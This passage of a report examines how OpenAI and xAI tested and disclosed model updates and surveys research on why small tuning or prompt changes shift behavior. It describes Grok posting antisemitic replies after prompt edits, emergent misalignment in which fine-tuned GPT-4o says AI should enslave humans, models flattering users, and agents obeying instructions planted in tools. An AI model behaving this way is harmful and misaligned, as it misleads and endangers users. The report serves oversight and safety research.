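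The addendum does establish a gap in testing. OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. It therefore knew on August 7 that it could not measure such distress well, yet it changed the tone of its default model eight days later. OpenAI had also withdrawn a model over its tone less than four months before, which weakens any defence that the change was subtle and that the company had checked for sycophancy.

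### The October update and the router

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 3 update, which it says cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. That day, it justified its new routing of conversations about distress by saying that GPT-5 Instant now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on them. This claim implies that OpenAI had already compared the two models. OpenAI also created the new tests as part of the same launch. It most likely evaluated the update before release and published the evidence 24 days later.

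The November card gives scores for both models, so outsiders can check the comparison. GPT-5 Instant scored far better than GPT-5 Thinking on mental health, at 0.944 against 0.466. It did somewhat worse on self-harm, scoring 0.893 against 0.959 where users expressed an intent to harm themselves and 0.943 against 0.979 where they asked for instructions. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, and the self-harm gaps may be partly noise. Still, "just as well" understated how Instant compared for people with delusions and may have overstated it for people thinking about suicide, and users couldn't have known either until November.

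Before October, OpenAI routed people in acute distress to reasoning models, which were safer than the August version of GPT-5 Instant (0.251). But routing protects people only to the extent that the model they reach is safe for their kind of conversation, and any delusional users sent to GPT-5 Thinking reached a model that scored 0.466, failing more than half of the test.

OpenAI has since removed most automatic switching between quick and reasoning models, first for free users and then, on September 14, 2026, for Plus and Pro subscribers, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The release note does not specify which conversations are switched or to which model, so OpenAI could change that rule without anyone outside noticing.

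### Did the new tests become routine?

OpenAI largely did evaluate its numbered models before release. It wrote in the GPT-5.1 card that it had added the mental health and emotional reliance tests to its safety review before deployment, and it published the results on launch day. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health and 0.945 on emotional reliance, both lower than the scores of the October model it replaced. Early measurements from live A/B tests pointed to a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, both with low confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

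OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025 with its own system card. The announcement, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, describes the safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That suggests the tests carried over, though the announcement does not list them. By the following spring, OpenAI had expanded its tests. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes "dynamic" mental health tests, in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. The older tests graded only the final answer, but the dynamic ones grade every answer, which is closer to how a long conversation goes wrong.

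OpenAI published far fewer safety scores for updates between numbered models. It published none for the February 10 update to GPT-5.2 Instant, which changed the model's tone and its answers to people seeking advice. It published scores for the May and June 2026 updates to GPT-5.5 Instant only in the August card. The delay hid good results as well as bad ones. The June version scored 0.967 on the dynamic self-harm test, up from 0.852 for the May version and 0.839 at launch, but OpenAI did not publish that result for six weeks.

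OpenAI published a full set of scores on the day it released the August 2026 update, which it had not done for the warmer GPT-5. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.901 on the same self-harm test, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable answers during live experiments, and it released the model while promising to investigate why the two results differed.

The August card also repeated a pattern from October 2025, in which OpenAI published a new test together with a model that did better on it than its predecessor. This time the new tests covered users under 18. On eating disorders, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.635 and its replacement scored 0.808. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on these tests, which for a gap that wide implies a small test. The timing has an innocent explanation, since engineers need a way to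 measure a problem they are trying to fix, and the test and the fix get finished together. But it means that users learn how badly a model handled something at about the time they stop using it.

Addenda can also leave the record for one model spread across several documents, because OpenAI retests some things and refers back to an earlier card for the rest. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI added its first results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna as an appendix to the card for a different model, GPT-6 Astra. It then published a supplement on both models in October and a separate addendum on Luna. The Astra card does have a dated log of changes, so readers can follow what OpenAI added and when.

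### The promises of May 2025

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce its updates, including "subtle" ones, and it has mostly done so. It announced fourteen of the seventeen updates in the first table on the day it released them. It released the o4-mini snapshot without an announcement only a month after the promise, and it also didn't announce the cuts in thinking time in January 2026. The cut to the Extended setting was an accident, but OpenAI made the others on purpose because it had seen that users preferred faster answers.

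OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations, and it did this well in two release notes from June 2025. In one, it warned that a voice update might cause odd variations in pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling advertisements or background music. In the other, it warned that a search update could make answers longer. The later notes on text models contain no similar warnings. OpenAI now reports declines in its cards, when it publishes one, so users who read only the release notes will learn about improvements but not declines.

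Outsiders can't confirm whether OpenAI still tests for sycophancy before each release. It had such tests for GPT-5 and used them again on August 15, but neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the card for the August 2026 update includes a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the tests every time, and its emotional reliance test measures some of the same behavior.

OpenAI's clearest progress is on its promise to improve offline tests and A/B tests. It has built harder tests from real failures and simulated long conversations, and its A/B tests now measure how often a model gives harmful answers as well as how much people like it. It has also taken some steps toward measuring adherence to the Model Spec. On October 27, 2025, the day of the GPT-5 addendum, it extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and the under-18 tests of August 2026 follow the Spec's rules for teenagers.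 Neither card has a score for the Spec as a whole.

There is less evidence that OpenAI gave expert testers more say. The 170 mental health experts helped shape the October update, but that does not show that they could have stopped one. The closest thing in the release notes to an opt-in "alpha" test for users is a temporary early-access switch for business and university customers when GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI had promised alpha tests only "in some cases".

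OpenAI also promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. It has not reported blocking one. It released GPT-5.1 Instant with lower scores on mental health than its predecessor, and GPT-5.6 Sol with a lower score on self-harm, and both times it pointed to reassuring or inconclusive results from live tests. These releases differ from the April 2025 update because the live tests counted harmful answers rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on self-harm than GPT-5.5 Instant had at launch. But when harmful answers are as rare as OpenAI says they are, a small live test that finds no increase is weak evidence that there was none, and a significantly worse result on a safety test deserves more weight.

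## What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions?

OpenAI's worst update changed a model's weights, but Elon Musk's company xAI had its worst trouble in 2025 after changing the text and software around its model, Grok. People use Grok as a chatbot in apps and on the web. On X, the social network Musk owns, anyone can also tag the public account @grok under a post and get a reply in the thread. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, users had begun asking it to settle their arguments. Mistakes in these replies are public, and X users spotted all three incidents below.

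### February: the instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, users found a new line in its system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change in posts on X (Fortune, 2025). He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture had made it without asking anyone. xAI removed the line after people pointed it out.

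Babuschkin said that Musk had played no part and that "the system is working as it should", meaning that xAI let users read its prompts. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves a post, which Babuschkin later deleted, saying that users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok.

The open prompt did let users find the line quickly. Ordinary safety tests probably would have missed it, because they look for forbidden content, and an answer that leaves out two names looks normal. But the incident also showed that one employee could change Grok's answers to the public without a second person's approval. Users can find such an edit in an open prompt only after it goes live, and only if someone looks.

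### May: the "unauthorized modification"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the @grok bot. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists such replies to questions about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. CNBC got the same kind of answer when it tested the bot.

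xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. An employee had got around the company's review process. By the next day Grok seemed normal, but xAI disclosed neither who had made the edit nor how, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* noted. Grok itself gave conflicting accounts. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, and told someone else that its prompt required it to accept the claim as real. A chatbot can often repeat its prompt accurately, but it can also make one up, so neither answer is worth much.

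xAI promised three things. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team, working around the clock, to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* that if a prompt was the cause, xAI had "deployed without sufficient testing". That is fair, although better tests would not have helped much if an employee could get around them. The useful control is software that blocks a prompt from being deployed until a second person has approved it. xAI has not said whether its new checks work that way.

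Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, had called for companies to publish their prompts with version histories. When xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, she added a note in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* saying that publication could be a good thing, or it could be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

### July: sixteen hours of old instructions

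On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He had complained for weeks that it was "parroting legacy media". PolitiFact reported that xAI edited Grok's published prompts that weekend. xAI told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users objected when Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

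At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI made a separate change, to code that prepares each request before it reaches the model. The update added eleven lines of discontinued instructions to what @grok received. The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's later statement in full, including those lines. Over the next day, @grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to sixteen members of Congress in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

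xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched @grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. If "morning" means before noon, the bot stayed up for at least three hours after the company knew, two months after it had promised constant monitoring.

To find the cause, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of the input, such as one line at a time, and checking whether the behavior goes away. It blamed three of the eleven lines:

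- a description of the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an order to pick up the tone and context of a post and answer in the same vein
- an order to write as a person would and be engaging, without repeating what the post had already said

These lines could work together. If ten people in a thread are trading antisemitic jokes and an eleventh tags @grok, the first line removes a reason to hold back, the second tells the bot to match their tone, and the third tells it to be engaging and add something new. xAI similarly found that the bot had prioritized consistency with earlier posts in the thread over answering responsibly or refusing.

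xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code, and replayed the X threads that had triggered the behavior to confirm the fix. It also said it had added monitoring and "pre-release processes", but did not describe them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI was publishing the bot's new system prompt.

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, the weights were the same before and after 11 p.m. on July 7, and any test of the model alone would have given the same scores on both days. A system card could have been accurate in every number and no use as a warning. Grok 3, which CBS News identified as the model behind the posts, did not even have one at launch. *Grok Grok*, a review written soon after its release, complained that on safety the public was "totally in the dark".

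xAI does not test only the model, however. The same statement describes two stages of checks. When the company has a new version of the model, it tests that version by itself. It then connects the model to @grok and tests the whole thing, with the bot's own prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. This second stage is the right sort of test for the July fault. But in xAI's description, both stages begin with a new model, and on July 7 there wasn't one.

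The statement does open with a broader claim that xAI evaluates "changes to @grok" before releasing them. xAI has not said whether the July 7 update passed those evaluations or skipped them because it counted as routine code. On July 21 the members of Congress asked the company whether it had followed its usual process for the May 14 and July 4 updates, and whether any test had shown signs of antisemitism beforehand. Their letter did not mention the July 7 change.

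### Could a few lines of text have done this?

Many people doubted that a prompt change had caused Grok's behavior. In *Grok 4* (2025), Willison first guessed that the "politically incorrect" line in the published prompt was responsible. Ian Bicking, a software developer, replied that it was "very credulous" to blame a system prompt, because small edits do not push other companies' models into Nazism or rape fantasies. Bicking added that if the edit did unlock the behavior, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to safety than its competitors.

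Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was the more likely cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said a company that wanted to prevent hateful replies would do it in post-training, or at least run a separate program to detect them. He compared relying on one line of a prompt for this to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *No, Grok, No* that the same line would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave this way.

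All three wrote before xAI's explanation came out, and they were discussing a line that xAI did not blame. The revived lines are cruder than the published one but still mild compared with what @grok posted, so the objection applies to them too.

Two pieces of evidence support xAI's account. First, the company said that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz found no reports of trouble in the private version of Grok. A model retrained on hateful material would probably have caused trouble in both places. Second, the ablation, if xAI reported it correctly, showed that the behavior depended on those lines.

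But ablation can only show which lines mattered for this particular model, not whether a better-trained model would have gone wrong with the same lines, and xAI published no figures from its experiments. The prompt may therefore have triggered the behavior while weak training made it so extreme. In that case, "independent of the underlying language model" is true of the change but misleading about the damage. xAI's first response to the incident gives this some support, since the company said it had now "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Such a filter would have limited the harm whether the prompt or the training was at fault.

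xAI's statement covers only the sixteen hours when the revived code was active, but the problems may have started earlier. Mowshowitz describes partisan answers first, then a reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood, and only then the Hitler posts. If the Hollywood reply came before 11 p.m. on July 7, the revived code cannot explain it, and the July 4 changes become the most likely cause.

### What publishing the prompts achieved

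The three blamed lines were not in the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May. Willison looked through the history of the grok-prompts repository on GitHub and could not find the sentence about offending people. Old code automatically added the lines to the published prompt before it went to the model, so even an accurate and complete copy of the prompt file would not have contained them. Readers of the repository therefore could not see the full prompt that the model received.

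Publishing the prompt also led outsiders to blame the wrong line. They blamed the "politically incorrect" sentence because they could see it, much as they had blamed the "vibe" line in ChatGPT's leaked prompt in April. xAI deleted the sentence after the incident, apparently because it suspected it too. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that a version of the sentence returned a few days later, now asking for "empirical evidence" to support such claims.

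Willison thought xAI's manual publishing was "clearly not adequate for the job" and that the repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent late or forgotten updates. To reveal the July fault, the company would have to publish the text the model receives after all the code has run, leaving out users' own posts.

Publishing the prompts worked better on July 15. Users had noticed that Grok 4, released on July 9, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI announced that it had adjusted the prompts and posted the changes, so anyone could see what had changed and when. Willison could link to the exact edit, which told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI did not show that the new instruction worked.

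*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering in language models, used xAI's published Grok 4 prompt as its neutral baseline. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reviewed eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading chatbots, and that xAI did so regularly.

That review came out in November 2025, the month the updates stopped. According to xAI's GitHub page, the company updated grok-prompts on September 2 and then not again until November 18, the day after Grok 4.1 came out. In September 2026 the page, by then renamed SpaceXAI, still listed November 18 as the date of the latest update, although the company had updated several of its other repositories that summer. It is more likely that the company stopped publishing Grok's instructions than that nobody edited them in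 ten months that included several new models. DiResta had predicted that publication might not last, though there is no evidence that embarrassment ended it.

### The New York Times test

Because xAI had published its successive prompts, the New York Times could measure their effect on Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They asked Grok these questions through its API under each prompt and compared the answers.

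One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (FlowingData, 2025) quotes the Times as reporting that by July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, chiefly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. At most about six of the 41 questions therefore had answers that moved in neither direction.

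The reporters could change the prompt while keeping the model the same, so differences between the May and July answers should come from the prompts, apart from the ordinary variation in a chatbot's replies. They also tested the version sold to businesses, which runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, closer to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that the public Grok's slant came mostly from its prompt, at least on survey questions.

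The test has limits, and some of them matter for the question of what X users were shown:

- It cannot detect changes in the weights. xAI moved from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in July, and a model that answers through the API at the time of the test may not be the one that answered on X in May.
- It covers only prompts that xAI published, so it cannot recreate the sixteen hours of July 7 and 8.
- It leaves out the surrounding thread and the search results, which is where the July instructions did their damage.
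- It counts the direction of each move. A small shift in wording and a complete reversal both count once, and a move to the right may make an answer more accurate or less.

Even the unprompted version may have had some instructions. The repository includes text that xAI inserts before API requests, so a tester who sends no system prompt may still get a model that has one.

Although Grok's answers shifted right overall, a third moved left, which is evidence that xAI could not set Grok's politics precisely by editing its instructions. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and WBUR (2025) reported that the answer became "low fertility rates". He could change an answer he had noticed, but the same edits also moved answers to other questions that he presumably had not looked at.

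### xAI's model cards

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, its name for a system card, one day after switching off @grok. More than a week later, Fortune reporter Nolan (2025) wrote that xAI said it had evaluated the model internally but had given no details. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after launch.

Many of the scores in the Grok 4 model card depended on a system prompt. xAI wrote that it had added one "on top of our safety training" to reduce much of the bad behavior described in the card. With the company's refusal policy in the prompt, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests. An instruction to be honest made it lie less often, and a warning about jailbreaks made attacks much less successful. xAI relied mainly on instructions in the prompt to limit deception, political bias and sycophancy.

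Putting safety instructions in the system prompt was a reasonable way to make a model safer, and xAI was open about it. But six weeks earlier, the company had lost control of a system prompt for sixteen hours. Anyone who edited or removed the safety instructions would have invalidated the scores without changing the model. xAI reported no scores without the prompt, so readers can't tell how much the results depended on it. The company directed readers to grok-prompts for the text of its consumer prompts but did not identify the version it had tested.

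The card also gives no separate results for @grok, where the July incident happened. xAI said it measures political bias because Grok answers people on X and could affect public debate, but it published bias, deception and sycophancy scores only for the API version.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, 2026, describes a different approach. The company now trained the model to refuse harmful requests and penalized bad behavior during reinforcement learning, and the card does not mention a safety prompt. The results are mixed. The figures below are rates of bad behavior, so lower is better, and the last two rows come from an automated audit that xAI ran on both models for the 2026 card.

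| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests in chat | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Obeys malicious instructions planted in its tools (AgentDojo) | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Cooperates with misuse as an agent | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The same, when the system prompt encourages misuse | 0.16 | 0.32 |

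The jump from 0.02 to 0.33 on planted instructions would make sense if the earlier score had depended on a warning in the prompt, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. In the last row, which bears on Bicking's objection, a bad system prompt made no difference to Grok 4's rate of misuse in this audit but nearly doubled Grok 4.20's. xAI called this a side effect of teaching the model to follow system prompts better. Training can therefore make a model safer under its normal instructions but more dangerous when somebody changes them, so xAI has more reason than before to test each edit.

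Three newer models have followed, according to the announcements on the website of xAI, which has called itself SpaceXSI there since SpaceX bought it in February 2026 (SpaceXSI, 2026). Grok 4.5 came out on July 16 and reached X and the consumer apps on July 22. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 and Grok 4.7 on September 21. The list of announcements doesn't mention model cards, even for models that have them, but it includes one outside safety result. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 detects and refuses dangerous biology queries more reliably than any other leading system. The 2026 model card covers none of the three models, and the latest prompts on GitHub in September were older than all of them.

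## Why can a small change in tuning or instructions shift behavior so much?

OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on a new mix of reward signals, and xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on three lines of text. Outsiders can't check either explanation, but researchers have deliberately caused similar faults by changing one thing about a model, then compared its answers before and after.

### Warmth and accuracy

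In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether making a model friendlier also makes it less accurate. The three Oxford researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama. The figures below come from the revised version, which Nature published in April 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

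The researchers gave the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

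The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user offered a wrong answer as their own belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A company that ran only those tests would have concluded that little besides the tone had changed.

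To check that warmth was the cause, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold, concise style and fine-tuned Qwen-32b, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The researchers suspect that warm human writing often avoids contradicting people, so a model that learns the warmth also learns to avoid contradicting them.

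Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and added a control that the Oxford team had lacked, fine-tuning on the original replies without changing their tone. The table averages their results for three models of about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on three tests that both studies used.

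| Share of correct answers | Original model | Fine-tuned, tone unchanged | Fine-tuned, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning made these models less accurate whether or not it made them warmer. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the training data, which consisted of long chats, and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions. When they trained on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank.

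Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Small models seem to lose knowledge easily in fine-tuning, and the Oxford team's cold control used only larger ones. Neither team ran the tone-unchanged control on a large model, so the question is still open. If Shi and colleagues are right, even an update that doesn't change a model's tone could make it less accurate.

Mismatched training data can't explain what happens when researchers instruct a model to be warm without changing its weights. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses this way, though still up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction to GPT-4o-mini, and its TriviaQA score fell from 0.732 to 0.620. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the instruction raised the mathematics score from 0.390 to 0.646 and halved the medical reasoning score.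 Either result would have been hard to predict from the instruction.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on benign data sets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. But later results are mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a small Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics gave harmful answers less often than the original on one safety benchmark and more often on another. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that the update made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they ran.

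In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give violent advice and to assert that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. The researchers, who first reported the effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

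They then varied the training data. The effect did not appear with secure code, or with the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered more than the code itself, and that a model trained to secretly insert security holes into users' programs may be learning to be an assistant that harms people.

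The models trained on insecure code still usually refused openly harmful requests, so the refusal tests common in system cards could miss the change. The models gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked for answers in the form of code, as in the training data. Some models that had looked fine on plain questions gave misaligned answers in that format.

Follow-up studies in 2026 suggest that the effect is real but less general than it first appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that Betley's team had picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on a longer list fixed in advance was 6 percent.

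Schreiber and Goldstein found that the broad misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because coding skill and misalignment were less clearly separated during training in the model they followed. Early stopping is an easy precaution either way, but it works only if the developer tests for misalignment during training.

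Seemingly irrelevant details of the training data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to surface features. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences, such as unusual aesthetic tastes, gave misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time. Another team had reported 4 percent after training on insecure code. Low rates of misaligned answers may therefore be a side effect of any unusual training, and to check for this, a developer would need to compare the model with one trained on unusual but harmless data.

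Nobody has a full explanation of why the effect spreads. Betley and colleagues favor the idea that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behavior, so strengthening one for coding strengthens it everywhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, reporting that narrow training shifts a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The researchers could also use the model's activity before training to partly predict how misaligned its answers to a question would be afterward.

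### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, a method Anthropic published in 2025, uses this internal activity. As a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The method treats a trait such as sycophancy as a direction in the space of those numbers, so a model whose activations lie further along that direction should flatter more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can find and use the direction from only a written description of the trait.

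1. A language model turns the description into two sets of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, and a list of questions on which the answers should differ.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions, while engineers record its activations at one layer, a stage in its computation.
3. The engineers average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, *v*.
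4. They check *v* by steering, which means adding α*v* to the activations while the model writes. If a positive α makes the answers more flattering and a negative α makes them less so, the vector tracks sycophancy.
5. They can then score any answer by projecting its activations onto *v*, which takes a single dot product.
6. To screen training data, they score the answers in the data set and the answers that the model would have given to the same prompts by itself. If the training answers score much higher on sycophancy, training will probably push the model in that direction.

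Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's own answers average 1.0 on the sycophancy direction with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a proposed data set averages 1.8. The data set's average is two standard deviations toward flattery, and engineers could remove the highest-scoring examples before training. This works on a fixed set of written answers, but in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI blamed for the GPT-4o fault, the model writes its answers during training, so there is no finished data set to screen.

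*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes one way engineers can check the model during training instead. At each saved stage, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average its activations and project the average onto each trait direction taken from the original model. A steady drift toward a bad trait would be a reason to pause training and investigate.

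Directions may also explain why training one trait changes another. If training moves a model a distance *d* along the warmth direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the one for complying with requests, the model also moves *d* cos θ toward compliance. At a cosine of 0.5, half the movement carries over. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes this as the reason training for warmth weakened its models' safety, a side effect that Ibrahim and colleagues did not see in theirs. But the measured cosine was high only for a small Llama, and was already low for the Mistral and Qwen models before any training, so the geometry can't be the whole explanation.

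*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of one small model, each fine-tuned toward a different trait. About half of the movement in their activations was a drift they all shared, and even models trained toward opposite traits moved in broadly the same direction. The models' behavior showed six groups of traits, but only empathy also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. These measurements used the direction in which training moved the model, which is different from a persona vector, but they suggest that activations match behavior only loosely.

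Carefully filtered training data can still produce sycophancy, as it did in two 2026 studies cited in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026). A persona vector is probably most useful as an early warning of which behavior engineers need to test.

### Changing only the system prompt

*FIGS* tests sycophancy in longer conversations. A simulated user talks to a model over five messages each way, pressing it to endorse a bad decision or a false belief, and a separate model grades the transcript. The researchers ran eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, under an ordinary system prompt and under one that tells the model to put accuracy first, keeping each model's weights the same.

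Sycophancy fell in every model under the accuracy prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate dropped from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4 to 3.1 percent. The models also became colder. In separate scenarios that tested whether a reply acknowledged what the user had shared, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent and Astra's from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. Sycophancy rates varied by only 3 to 5 points between repeat runs and coldness rates by 4 to 11, so chance can't account for changes this large.

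A company that measured only sycophancy would have called the new prompt a great success. The researchers then wrote a third prompt that asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more on the four models they tried, without making the models colder, although they had tuned the prompt against their own grading rules.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied refusals. They gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing anything unsafe or asking for clarification. They then borrowed a method from psychology, signal detection theory, to separate two things that a refusal rate mixes together:

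- discriminability, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones
- the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which measures how reluctant the model is to refuse anything

Here *H* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. System prompts mostly changed the criterion, which fell from 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering to 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing. It fell in all 13 models, while discriminability stayed close to its average of about 2.37.

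Given those averages, the formulas imply that switching from the answering prompt to the refusing one would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74 to 81 percent, and refusals of harmless requests from about 4 to 7 percent. If a system card reported only the refusal rates for harmful requests, the new prompt would look like a safety improvement, when the model had mostly become more likely to refuse requests in general.

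The study's evidence is much weaker for leading commercial models, because the researchers could afford only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three they included. They also used a small Llama model as the grader, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on about 69 percent of a sample.

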